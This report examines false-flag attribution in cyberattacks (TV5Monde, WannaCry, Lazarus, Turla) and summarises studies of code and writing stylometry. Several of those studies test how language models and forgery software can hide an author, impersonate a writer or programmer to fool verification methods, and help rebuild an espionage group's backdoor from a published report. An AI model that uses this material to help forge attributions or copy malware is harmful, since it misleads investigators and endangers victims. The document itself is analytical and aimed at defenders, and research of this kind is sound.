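The hackers who took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in April 2015 used a simpler deception, a false claim of responsibility. Calling themselves CyberCaliphate, they posted jihadist messages on the station's website and social media pages, with threats against French soldiers and what they said were the identity cards of soldiers' relatives. According to AFP's *France TV Cyberattack Probe Focused on ‘Russian Hackers’*, the station needed 18 hours to resume full operations. Jihadists had killed 17 people in France three months earlier, and the interior minister said the evidence suggested terrorism. The head of the French cybersecurity agency, Guillaume Poupard, urged caution, and by June investigators were looking at APT28, another name for the Russian group Sofacy. In February 2015, CyberCaliphate had also sent death threats to five American military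 wives. AP's *Russian Threatened American Military Wives By Posing As IS Hackers* reported that the Russian group had been trying to break into the women's email at about the same time, and that many of them still blamed Islamic State sympathisers when AP contacted them. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed CyberCaliphate among the GRU's names in 2018. France did not formally accuse the GRU of the TV5Monde attack until April 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service*. The motive for the attack is still unclear.

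### What a text and code generator could supply

Lazarus needed someone who could write natural Russian and apparently had nobody. Current language models write fluent Russian, so a forger using one would be unlikely to make the mistakes that BAE's analysts found, and investigators would lose a useful test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of genuine Russian malware contains wording that a native speaker finds natural, but only 20% of malware with planted Russian does. Natural wording is then nearly five times as likely in genuine malware as in a forgery, and clumsy wording is 16 times as likely in a forgery. If forgers with language models also reach 95%, each kind of wording is equally likely in genuine and forged malware, and the quality of the Russian no longer helps investigators tell them apart. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as the reused backdoor and the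 connections from North Korea in the Lazarus case, which better Russian would not have removed.

Turla needed access to another group's systems, which a language model cannot generate. The Iranian implants obeyed only commands encrypted with the right keys, and a model cannot work out those secret values from published descriptions of the malware. A model also could not generate the group's current list of victims or the passwords to its control panels. It might write a program that resembled Neuron, but that program would not have given Turla control of any computer the Iranians had already infected. AI agents that can break into networks might help an attacker steal the keys, passwords and victim list. The attacker would then be carrying out a second intrusion, against people who know how intrusions work, and could leave traces there as well.

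CyberCaliphate needed a name, a logo and some threatening messages, and a model could produce all of these in any language. The messages were also easier to fake than a particular person's writing, because CyberCaliphate had no known author whose style they had to match. But they frightened people because they appeared on the pages of a television station that had just gone off the air, and the attackers had to break into the station to put them there. Better-written messages also could not have hidden the link between the hackers' website and Sofacy's servers.

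## Recognising programmers by their code, and attempts to fool the recogniser

The Russian words in Lazarus's malware and the forged header in Olympic Destroyer were single items that a forger could place in a file. Programmers also have habits that appear throughout their code, and a forger would have to imitate these across a whole program. Code stylometry means identifying a program's author from such habits. Researchers have tested it against human forgers, software built for forgery and, more recently, language models.

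### How software recognises a programmer

Two programmers who solve the same problem seldom write the same code. They may differ in layout, such as whether they indent with tabs or spaces, and in vocabulary, such as the variable names and commands they prefer. The least visible differences are in syntax, the way statements fit inside one another. Researchers study syntax by converting the code into an abstract syntax tree, in which the instruction "if x is negative, return 0" becomes a branch labelled "if", with one smaller branch for the test and another for the return. Deeply nested instructions produce a tall tree, and changing the spacing or comments does not alter the tree.

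In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) measured these habits in C++ programs from Google Code Jam. Thousands of people in this contest solved the same problems independently, so differences between two solutions came from the programmers and not from the task. For each program, they counted such things as tabs, comments, loops and uses of each word, and how often one kind of statement sat directly inside another. Nine programs from each of 250 contestants gave them about 120,000 different measurements. They kept the 928 most useful, of which 44% concerned syntax, 1% layout and the rest vocabulary.

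The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. They used a random forest, which consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as whether "while" loops exceed a certain share of the code, and it ends in an author's name. Training selects questions that separate the known authors well. The random forest labels a new program with the name that the most trees produce.

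The classifier learned each contestant's style from eight programs of about 70 lines each. It then identified the author of 98% of programs among 250 contestants, and of 93% or 94% (the paper gives both figures) among 1,600. Earlier studies had reached 97% with 30 programmers and 67% with 46. Skilled programmers were easier to recognise than less skilled ones. Accuracy remained high on code disguised with commercial tools.

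The true author of a contest program was always among the candidates. An investigation would be harder because the real author may be missing from the list. A classifier of this kind always picks a listed name, so its answer would then be wrong. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mentioned tracing malware authors as a possible use but stressed that they had not studied it directly. They also left resistance to deliberate manipulation to later research.

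Careful attackers, they noted, may leave only compiled programs behind. Compiling discards comments and layout, usually removes variable names, and can rearrange much of the rest. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan and six colleagues (2015) converted compiled programs back into approximate source code, then combined measurements of that code with measurements of the machine instructions. They identified the right contestant 96% of the time among 100 candidates and 83% of the time among 600. The team also tested the method on code from single-author projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and from a leaked hacker forum. They concluded that programmers who want to stay anonymous need "extreme countermeasures".

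### Forgeries by hand

Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, had 28 programmers try to deceive the classifier. Most were professionals, and none had special training in forgery. Each studied code by two Code Jam contestants, then rewrote a program by one of them to try to pass it off as the other's work.

The researchers ran the forgeries through the 2015 classifier, which they had trained on 5, 20 or 50 contestants. It correctly identified the authors of more than 80% of genuine programs, even with 50 candidates. It attributed 61% of the participants' first attempts to the contestant they were imitating. Participants could then check their work against the classifier and revise it, which raised the rate to 70%. The share of forgeries that hid the original author, meaning the classifier did not name them, rose from 73% to 80%.

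The five imitated contestants had the most code in the collection, about 43 programs each, so the classifier had an unusual amount of material on them. The forgers seemed to do better with more candidates, succeeding 67% of the time with 5 contestants on the list and 73% with 50. With only 27 usable forgeries, the difference is about two forgeries. If the trend is real, it would matter to investigators because their lists of possible groups are long.

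Simko and colleagues then asked 21 other programmers, mostly students, to act as analysts. Each learned one contestant's style and judged whether that contestant had written each of 12 new programs. The analysts did not know that four of the 12 were forgeries. The forgeries fooled them 57% of the time, although they judged 93% of the genuine programs correctly. After the researchers warned them that some of the programs might be forged, they judged the same 12 again. The forgeries then fooled them only 24% of the time, but the analysts' accuracy on genuine programs fell to 76%.

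The warning therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than a third of the programs are forged. If 10 out of 100 programs were forged, unwarned analysts with these error rates would make about 12 mistakes and warned analysts about 24, nearly all of them about genuine code. False flags are probably much rarer than one in three in real attacks, although missing one may do more harm than doubting a genuine clue.

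In a final test, the analysts saw a forgery next to a genuine program that the imitated contestant had written for the same problem. They picked the wrong one 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Some forgeries deceived every version of the classifier and no human, while others did the reverse. An investigator who uses both the classifier and human analysts may therefore catch forgeries that either alone would miss.

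### Forgeries by software

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, automated the forger's work with software that altered programs without changing what they did, using the recogniser's output as a guide. They tested it on code by 204 Code Jam contestants and on two recognisers, the 2015 method and another team's neural network that relied on vocabulary alone. The recognisers were right 90% and 88% of the time on unaltered programs. Accuracy fell to 1% after the software altered the programs to hide who wrote them.

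To test imitation, the researchers picked 20 contestants at random and had the software disguise each one's programs as the work of each of the other 19. The 2015 recogniser attributed the disguised programs to the chosen target in 77% of cases, and the neural network did so in 81%. The software had two extra samples of the target's code in these tests, and without them the rates fell to 71% and 69%. When the software could not consult the real recogniser and had to practise on a substitute trained on separate samples, it deceived the 2015 recogniser in 52% of cases.

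The alterations were small, usually no more than ten lines in programs averaging 74 lines, and every altered program still gave the right output on the contest's test data. Fifteen students and professionals tried to tell altered programs from untouched ones and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Quiring and colleagues concluded that anyone could use such recognisers to trigger false accusations, so relying on them was dangerous.

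The 2015 recogniser was wrong about 10% of the time, and its mistakes were spread over 203 other people, so it gave any particular wrong name about once in 2,000 programs. A match is therefore roughly 1,800 times as likely if the named programmer wrote the code as if an unrelated programmer did, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. If the alternative is a forger using this software, the ratio is only 90 ÷ 77, or about 1.2. If we assume for illustration that one in 100 of the other possible authors is such a forger, the ratio is about 110. That is still strong evidence, but 16 times weaker than if there were no forgers.

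The 52% result is probably the most relevant to real false flags, because a hacking group cannot normally test its work on the investigators it hopes to deceive. Even that result depended on a substitute that worked the same way as the real recogniser. The forged programs were also short solutions to contest problems, far simpler than an espionage tool that a team has developed for years.

### Language models as forgers

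Quiring's software relied on rules that its makers had written for C and C++. A language model can rewrite code in any common programming language on request, so it could let people who could not build such software alter code in this way.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restyle Java code. They first trained a random forest on code from open-source GitHub projects, and it correctly classified 95% of the programs held back for testing. They gave the models ten samples and collected 16 new versions of each, 160 in all. GPT-3.5's versions misled the classifier in 24% of cases and GPT-4's in 29%.

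Pordanesh and Tan could test 80 of the new versions by putting each one back into its original project. Of these, 46 (58%) compiled and passed the project's tests, 33 did not compile, and one compiled but failed a test. Only eight of the 80 (10%) both worked and misled the classifier.

Ten samples are too few to support a general rate. One misled the classifier in 12 of its 16 versions, more than a quarter of all the successes, and another never misled it. The classifier also identified code by project, not by author. Files in one project often share names and conventions whoever writes them, so a version could have counted as a success because it lost those shared features, even if the author's own habits remained. Some of the requests asked the models to adopt a particular style, but Pordanesh and Tan measured only whether the classifier still named the original project, so their results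 cannot show whether the code would have passed as a chosen author's.

A larger study, *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025), also tested only attempts to hide who wrote the code. It used language models both to recognise programmers and to disguise their code. The recognisers were seven models specialised in code and trained further on 12,000 samples from 463 developers. They averaged 96% accuracy on contest programs and GitHub projects, but 67% on short answers by 198 authors from LeetCode, a site where people practise programming problems. An older neural network reached 32% on the LeetCode answers.

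To test the recognisers, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produce 28 altered versions of each of 4,072 LeetCode programs. The altered programs were meant to do the same thing as the originals, but LeetCode accepted only 42% of the 114,016 versions as correct solutions. Of those, the researchers kept the 35,498 in which GPT-4o had made the requested changes and no others.

These versions misled the seven recognisers in 16% to 57% of cases, compared with 42% for the older neural network. The 57% was for a model that the researchers could train only in part because they lacked computer memory, and none of the other six exceeded 29%. Accuracy and robustness did not go together, and the most accurate recogniser on LeetCode was the easiest of those six to mislead. The researchers attribute this to the larger models relying on a few telling features, while the smaller ones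 spread their attention over many.

Each altered version contained only one kind of change, so the percentages are not an upper limit on what a forger could achieve. The researchers also tested an older attack method that uses knowledge of the recogniser's inner workings. It succeeded in 72% of cases on average, compared with 21% for GPT-4o on the same kind of change, so access to the recogniser again helped the forger greatly.

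The loss of function in both studies is weak evidence of what a forger could do today, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind current models, which produce working code far more reliably. Newer models would not necessarily be better at disguising an author, since code can work perfectly and still show its author's habits.

Dipongkor and colleagues left out imitation because earlier research had found that hiding authorship was easier. But a forger who wants to blame a particular group has to imitate it, and the best figures on imitating code style in these studies still come from the 2018 participants and the 2019 software.

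### Asking a language model who wrote the code

The classifiers described so far need training on many samples from each candidate. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, instead asked general-purpose language models to identify a programmer without any such training. They gathered recent C++ code by 500 GitHub authors and gave the models one known sample per author. Since 500 samples did not fit into a single request, they ran a tournament. The model compared a piece of unlabelled code with up to 12 candidates at a time, and the best match from each group went on to the next round. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each identified the right author about 65% of the time. Needing only one known sample could help investigators, who often have very little code from a suspect.

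Choi and colleagues then tested the models on forgeries made by older software, including Quiring's. They showed a model two programs and asked whether the same person had written both. When the same person had written both but one was disguised, the model wrongly answered "no" in 44 to 88 of 100 cases, depending on the model, the wording of the question and the forgery software. When different people had written them and one had been altered to look like a match, the model wrongly answered "yes" in only 3 to 26 of 100.

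Language models seem much harder to fool with imitation than the earlier recognisers, but this is partly because they tend to answer "no" to any altered program. That tendency also makes it easier for programmers to hide their authorship. In addition, the forging software had been tuned against other recognisers, not these models. Over both kinds of test, the models were right only 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Warning them that some samples might be disguised raised the best result to 70%, but slightly reduced accuracy in some other set-ups. A warning had helped Simko's human analysts more, though it also made them doubt genuine code.

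### Forged changes to open-source projects

Attackers have already posed as particular programmers. On 28 March 2021, someone added two changes to the source code of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. One was under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created the language, and the other was under the name of Nikita Popov, one of its main developers. Both changes looked like typo fixes but contained a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's servers. The project's maintainers caught the changes before any official release.

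Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, examined whether style could expose such impostors. They used authorship verification, which tests whether two texts or programs have the same author and so does not require the true author to be on a list. They took 398,505 changes made by 4,474 developers between 2005 and 2026 from the history of Linux, the open-source operating system, which records every change with a short message explaining it. They trained a language model to place changes by the same person close together, then tested it on 672 developers whose work it had never seen.

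The reported AUC (area under the curve) is 0.93. This is the probability that the model rates a random pair of changes by the same developer as more alike than a random pair by two different developers. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the model always ranks the pairs correctly. With only the code, the AUC was 0.91. With only the messages, it was 0.93, practically the same as with both. Most of the useful signal was therefore already in the messages, which were a sentence or two of English.

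An AUC does not show how many false alarms a project would get. Ravich and Fire measured that separately by putting the wrong developer's name on 10% of the test changes. When the model was set to flag 1% of genuine changes, it caught 74% of the mislabelled ones. In a project with 10,000 genuine changes and one forged one, that would mean about 100 false alarms and a 74% chance of catching the forgery. They therefore propose using the method to decide which changes people should review first, and advise against blocking changes automatically.

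They applied the Linux-trained model to PHP without further training and ranked 26,680 changes by 29 project members according to how far each departed from its supposed author's earlier work. Both forged changes came within the top 1.03%, so a reviewer working down the list would have seen 274 genuine changes before finding both. When the researchers ranked the changes by code alone, the forgeries fell near the middle of the list, where chance would have put them. Changes that small contain too little code to reveal a style, so the forgeries ranked high only when the model also used the messages attached to them.

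In the second case, a 2026 campaign called ForceMemo, attackers used stolen accounts to replace legitimate changes in hundreds of Python projects with malicious ones. Ravich and Fire could score 28 of the forgeries. In the typical project, only one genuine change ranked above the forged one. The inserted code was much longer than in the PHP case, and here the code was the better guide. The method did worst in a project where 126 of 300 changes ranked above the forgery, because the real owner's past work was so uneven that a stranger's contribution did not stand out.

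There is no sign in either case that the attackers tried to write like the people they impersonated. Ravich and Fire did not test deliberate imitation, so their good results apply only to impostors who do not attempt it. They expect messages to be easier to imitate than code. They did not remove changes that developers had made with the help of AI, so some of the recent "styles" in their data may belong partly to a language model.

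### Malware from named groups

None of these experiments used malware from a named threat group. Most of the programmers studied had worked alone under their own names or stable usernames, and the researchers had their source code. Investigators rarely have source code or samples from identified programmers who worked alone. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (2017) examined real malware, but its sources include a Microsoft collection that sorts samples by malware family, which does not identify who wrote them. Simko and colleagues point out that security companies keep any recognition systems of their own private, so better tests may exist that outsiders have not seen.

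A threat group may have only a handful of known programs, and investigators have usually assigned them to it by judgement. If one of those programs is a successful false flag, a classifier trained on them will learn the forger's style as part of the group's. A single program may also have several authors, and a group's membership changes over time. Programmers who follow common conventions also write in more similar styles. Dipongkor and colleagues found that misattributed code resembled other authors' work as closely as it resembled its own author's.

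Most attackers also leave compiled programs. Caliskan's results suggest that some personal style survives compiling, at least in small contest programs by one author. The forgers of 2018 and 2019, and the language models tested since, altered source code and were tested against recognisers that used source code. Their success rates cannot be applied to compiled malware, because compiling might make forgery harder by erasing the forger's careful imitation, or easier by erasing the forger's own habits.

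Even a perfect recogniser identifies only the programmer. Turla took over Iranian tools and Lazarus reused Russian exploits, so correctly identifying the programmers would have led investigators away from the groups that carried out the attacks.

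## Imitating a particular person's writing

Investigators search attackers' ransom notes, phishing emails and claims of responsibility for signs of the writer's language, region and habits. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, such signs suggested that the writers spoke Chinese, but governments later blamed North Korea. Language models could weaken this evidence because they write fluently in many languages, which hides where an author comes from, and may be able to imitate a particular person's style. In experiments, imitation has succeeded in anywhere from none to about half of cases.

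### The WannaCry ransom notes

WannaCry, a worm that began spreading on 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on each computer it infected and displayed a note demanding bitcoin. The note came in 28 versions, one for each language or script. Within two weeks, three analysts at the security company Flashpoint had compared them all.

*Attribution of the WannaCry ransomware to Chinese speakers* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduced the analysts' main findings. Only the English note and the two Chinese notes, in simplified and traditional characters, seemed to have been written by a person. When the analysts put the English note through Google Translate, the output was almost identical to the other notes. SecurityWeek's *Linguistic Analysis Suggests WannaCry Authors Speak Chinese* reported a match of at least 96%. The English was good, but it included the sentence "But you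 have not so enough time", which suggested that the author was not a native speaker.

The Chinese text read naturally, was longer than the others and had content they lacked. It also contained a typing error, "bangzu" where the author meant "bangzhu", or "help". Many people type Chinese by spelling the sound in Latin letters and choosing from suggested characters, so leaving out the "h" brings up the wrong character. A translation program would be unlikely to make that mistake. Flashpoint's analysts judged with high confidence that the author was fluent in Chinese, and that the wording was consistent with usage in southern China, Hong Kong, Taiwan or Singapore.

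The evidence for the writers' region was weaker than the evidence for their fluency in Chinese. It rested partly on "libai", a word for "week" that Flashpoint's analysts considered more common in the south. On Language Log, a reader from Beijing replied that they used the word all the time, and one from Singapore would have preferred a different word in writing. Victor Mair, who wrote the post, agreed with Flashpoint about the south because many southerners pronounce "zh" as "z", but he thought the note's word for software made Taiwan less likely. Flashpoint's analysts said that language alone could not establish the writers' nationality. They added that someone might have planted the Chinese traits to mislead, though they thought this unlikely.

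Seven months after the WannaCry attack, several governments blamed North Korea. Tom Bossert, the American homeland security adviser, called North Korea "directly responsible" (DW, *US and UK blame North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack*, 2017). The UK Foreign Office said it was "highly likely" that the North Korean group Lazarus was behind the attack, which had hit 300,000 computers in 150 countries (*Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks*, 2017). Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan made the same accusation, with Denmark's support (NCSC, *UK supports US charges against North Korean cyber actors*, 2021).

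In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part in a conspiracy that included WannaCry. An FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice covered the same ransom notes but focused more on the files that held them. The files carried a marker for Korean fonts, which a standard American copy of Windows would not normally add. Hidden timestamps suggested a computer set nine hours ahead of Greenwich, the time in South Korea and, until August 2015, in North Korea. The FBI's analysts thought a non-native speaker had probably written the notes in English, whereas Flashpoint's analysts thought the Chinese note might have come first.

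Fonts and timestamps are easy to fake, and the case against Lazarus relied more on code and servers. The earliest version of WannaCry contained a table of data that the FBI had found in malware from attacks on Sony Pictures and several banks. Investigators found no sign that the source code of the early versions had been public. In 2016, someone using a North Korean IP address connected to a server that the attackers later used with the second version. In the weeks before the attack and on the day itself, someone using a North Korean IP address visited a blog that had covered the software flaw WannaCry exploited.

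Flashpoint and the governments may both have been right, because a fluent Chinese speaker can work for North Korea. Park's résumé listed English and Chinese among his skills, and the FBI's wanted notice, *Park Jin Hyok*, lists Mandarin among his languages. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, he worked for a North Korean government front company with offices in China. None of this shows that he wrote the note. He had worked in Dalian, in north-east China, far from the places Flashpoint's analysts had in mind. A colleague could have written it, or the group could have paid someone to do so. The affidavit lists translation among the jobs required for attacks on this scale.

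Inferring the attackers' nationality from one writer's language would have been a mistake. SecurityWeek reported that James Scott, of the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, suspected that the attackers were Chinese soldiers working in their spare time or Chinese freelancers hired by North Korea. No public evidence shows that the Chinese wording was a false flag.

### Experiments on imitating an author

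Flashpoint's analysts looked for signs of a type of writer, but investigators can also use authorship verification to look for one person's habits. They could compare a new ransom note with older ones, and a forger would want the new note to seem to be by the same writer.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a person's writing well enough to pass authorship verification. They used emails by employees of the American company Enron, text and chat messages, and tweets, because forensic linguists often encounter these kinds of writing in criminal cases. For each kind, they picked one text by an unrelated author, gave GPT-4o samples of a target's writing, and had it rewrite the text as if the target were the author. They did this under four conditions, which differed in how much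 guidance the model received.

Zeng and Nini checked the imitations with six verification methods. N-gram tracing compares short sequences of characters, the ranking-based impostors method ranks the target's texts against other people's, and LambdaG models how a person uses grammatical words such as "the" and "of". AdHominem, LUAR and STAR are neural networks trained to recognise texts by the same author as similar. The researchers converted each method's scores into likelihood ratios.

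The great majority of the ratios favoured a different author. STAR gave the strongest evidence against the imitations, while AdHominem's ratios were often close to neutral and therefore inconclusive. Overall, the evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. Extra guidance did not consistently improve GPT-4o's imitations.

Two of the neural networks, STAR and LUAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher on the imitations. Since LUAR can't have rejected more than 100% of the imitations, it must have rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by other people and wrongly accepted at least 41%. A match from LUAR on these emails would therefore be weak evidence even if nobody had forged them, with a likelihood ratio of at most 100 ÷ 41, or about 2.4.

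Zeng and Nini attributed the higher rejection rates partly to vocabulary. GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the targets and repeated itself less, whereas people tend to reuse the same phrases. Zeng and Nini suggested that STAR and LUAR might be detecting machine-written text as well as the absence of the target's style. If so, these methods could also reject genuine messages that a hacking group wrote with a language model.

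GPT-4o was nearly two years old when Zeng and Nini published their results. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six newer models in December 2025 and January 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers with at least six reviews each, the researchers chose the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style. For each imitation, a model read three reviews by one person, each about 700 words long, and wrote a new one about a different type of product. With two sets of reviews per person and two sets of instructions, each model produced 400 imitations.

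Gupta and Ishihara judged the imitations with a version of LUAR that measures the distance between two texts. On genuine reviews, it distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the target's reviews was below the cutoff that best separated the two kinds of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. The other three models never succeeded.

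Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under one set of instructions, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones it had read. Under the other set, which forbade copying, they still contained 690. The researchers found only 58 identical sentences when they compared the human reviewers' own reviews with one another. In one imitation, a complaint about convincing Fitbit to add a feature became one about convincing "the developers". The other five models mostly reused phrases less than the human reviewers did, which fits Zeng and Nini's finding that models repeat too little.

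Gupta and Ishihara argue that copying should not count as imitating a style. A forger might not care about the difference if the text passed as genuine. But the test favoured copying, because the researchers compared each imitation with the reviews that the model had read. Comparing it with other reviews by the same person would have been stricter. Investigators who had the original reviews could also find copied sentences with a text search.

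Five of the six models imitated a reviewer more closely when that reviewer's own reviews were more alike. Reviewers with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate. The researchers had chosen the most consistent reviewers, so success rates for typical reviewers would probably be even lower.

An earlier experiment with much weaker models had more success. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) had two open-weight models from the French company Mistral, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, rewrite other people's stories in the styles of five prolific fan fiction writers. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so no provider sees how they are used. A single verifier, based on a neural network called BigBird, classified an average of 50% of Mistral 7B's imitations and 55% of Mixtral's as the target's work.

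Success rates for individual targets varied widely around these averages. Mistral 7B's ranged from 35% to 75%, and those of an older method based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, ranged from 11% to 77%. The paper's headline figure of 78% is for one writer, so it is weak evidence of how often a forger would succeed against a target chosen for political reasons.

Alperin and colleagues also tested how well models could hide an author's style. Mistral 7B succeeded in up to 83% of cases on fan fiction and 92% on tweets by celebrities. DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, reached 80% and 54%, while PEGASUS, a model designed for summarising, reached 6% on fan fiction. Hiding is easier than imitation because any move away from the author's own style will do, whereas an imitator has to match one particular style. The 92% for hiding and the 78% for imitation don't show how much easier it is,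 though, because they come from different kinds of text. The researchers did not report imitations of celebrities because the models might already have learned how celebrities write.

### Why the results differ

Model strength cannot explain why Alperin's imitations did best. Mistral 7B is far weaker than GPT-4o or any model that Gupta and Ishihara tested. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are generally much stronger than GPT-4o, yet they almost never passed.

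The choice of test probably mattered more. Alperin and colleagues relied on one verifier and on texts of about 260 words. Short texts give a verifier less evidence of an author's habits. Zeng and Nini gave their methods about 2,000 words of known writing by each tweet author. Their results also depended heavily on the method, and someone using only AdHominem would have concluded that many of the imitations were impossible to judge.

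The type of writing also affected the results, but not consistently. GPT-4o's emails were harder to reject than its tweets. In Alperin's tests of hiding authorship, the simplest way of using Mistral 7B succeeded 23% of the time on fan fiction and 90% on tweets, while DIPPER did better on fan fiction. A success rate for one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to another, and none of the three experiments used ransom notes or messages from hackers.

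The experiments also involved different amounts of effort. Zeng and Nini, like Gupta and Ishihara, studied what a person with little expertise could do. Alperin's team built a process with several steps and, for the GPT-2 method, trained the model further. The extra work did not reliably help, since the GPT-2 method beat Mistral 7B for only one of the five writers. No experiment changed the model, the text and the verifier one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

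Stronger models than those in these experiments are now available. They may be better at imitation, but progress in other skills does not guarantee it. Gupta and Ishihara call their results a snapshot and recommend repeating such tests regularly.

### Fooling a reader or a verification method

People imitated one another's writing long before language models could. Zeng and Nini recount that a British man, Jamie Starbuck, murdered his wife Debbie during a trip around the world and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The emails deceived some people who knew Debbie well, but when forensic linguists compared them in detail with her own writing, they found that he put semicolons in different places in the sentence than she did.

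Readers judge whether a message sounds plausible, often while distracted. Verification methods count habits that readers seldom notice, such as which small words follow one another, and compare the counts with those from known samples of the person's writing. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara asked people to judge their imitations. Both pairs warn that a text could fail verification and still convince a person, and cite earlier studies in which readers failed to detect imitations by language models.

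How closely a forger must imitate someone's writing depends on the purpose. A phishing email that poses as a message from a manager has to convince the recipient for long enough to open a file. A forger who wants analysts to blame a particular group has a harder task if the analysts have earlier texts by that group.

A match can also be weaker evidence of authorship than it seems if forgers use language models. Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 reviewers whose own reviews all fell within the cutoff for a match. Gemini's imitations fell within it 32.5% of the time, so for these reviewers a match is about three times as probable if the real person wrote the text as if Gemini did. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 40 times as probable. These ratios apply only to this group, and genuine texts by less consistent writers would fail to match more often.

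Verification also needs writing samples whose author is known. The linguists in the Starbuck case had emails that Debbie had certainly written, but a hacking group's notes, like its programs, may have several unknown authors. If a group hired a translator, as the WannaCry attackers may have done, a match would identify only the translator's work.

### Translation without mistakes

A language model can help hide an author without imitating anyone, because it can write without the non-native errors that investigators could use as evidence. Flashpoint's conclusions depended on the clumsy English sentence, the typing error in Chinese and the near-perfect match with Google Translate. A current model could write all 28 notes fluently, so the Chinese text would no longer stand out. Comparing the notes with a translation program's output would also be less useful, because a language model usually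 words its answer differently each time.

The Korean note was among those that matched Google Translate's output. If the American charges are correct, the attackers used a translation program for a language they spoke. This hid their own language, whether or not they intended it to. Flashpoint's analysts had raised the possibility that the writers used machine translation to mask their identity.

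State-backed groups already use language models to write in foreign languages. Google's threat analysts reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that APT42, an Iranian group, had used Gemini for translation and asked for fluent English. A group that does this no longer needs a member or a hired translator who writes the language well, so investigators lose the clues they could get from a poor writer's mistakes or a good writer's regional habits.

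Fluent wording will no longer suggest a native speaker, so investigators won't be able to use the test that exposed Lazarus's planted Russian words. Any remaining errors will be harder to interpret, because the author may have typed in a hurry or made the errors on purpose.

Better wording does not remove clues outside the text. In two versions of the WannaCry malware, the files containing the notes listed their author as "Messi". According to the US Department of Justice affidavit, the suspects had used the footballer's name in an email address, which was the recovery address for an account created from North Korea. A forger could have typed "Messi" into a file, but an email provider held the account records.

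Machine-written text may also carry traces of the model that produced it. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to identify whether a review came from a person or from one of six models, and the classifiers were right about 87% of the time. They recognised more than 95% of human reviews but fewer than 74% of Gemini's, and most often mistook Gemini's for human ones. The classifiers had been trained on examples from all six models, and an investigator may not know which models to include. Even a correct result would identify only the model an attacker had used, not the attacker.

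## Two experiments in copying a named hacking group

Two experiments imitated hacking groups that investigators track, whereas the experiments on code and prose imitated contest programmers, online shoppers and fan fiction writers. In 2025 researchers at a security company had a language model rebuild one group's malware from the company's own report. In 2026 a team from the Spanish company Alias Robotics and several partners had a model break into test networks while following the profiles of five groups, including Sandworm and Lazarus. Neither team showed its imitation to investigators who did not know its origin, so nobody knows how many investigators either imitation would have misled.

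### Rebuilding Earth Alux's tools from a report

Earth Alux is an espionage group that researchers link to China. Trend Micro's *The Espionage Toolkit of Earth Alux* describes its attacks on governments, telecommunications companies, manufacturers and others, in Asia and the Pacific from 2023 and in Latin America from about mid-2024. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and threat groups, dates the report to 31 March 2025. The report explains what the group's main backdoor and the tools that install and conceal it do, how the backdoor stores its settings, and how it exchanges messages with its operators. It does not include the tools' source code, and it marks several values in the settings and messages as unknown.

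Flores, Huq and colleagues, in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, used this report to test whether their own company's publications could help someone write malware by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote code that imitated the backdoor, the program that loads it and its way of communicating, first in Python and then in C. The researchers judged that the code resembled the original as far as the report had disclosed it, but turning it into a working tool still took technical skill. They added that more detailed reports help models write more accurate copies.

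Flores and colleagues published screenshots of the copy but no figure for how closely it matched the original. They did not run it through the kind of code comparison that linked Olympic Destroyer to three countries, or ask outside analysts to judge it. Their finding that an expert had to finish the code is the one most likely to be out of date.

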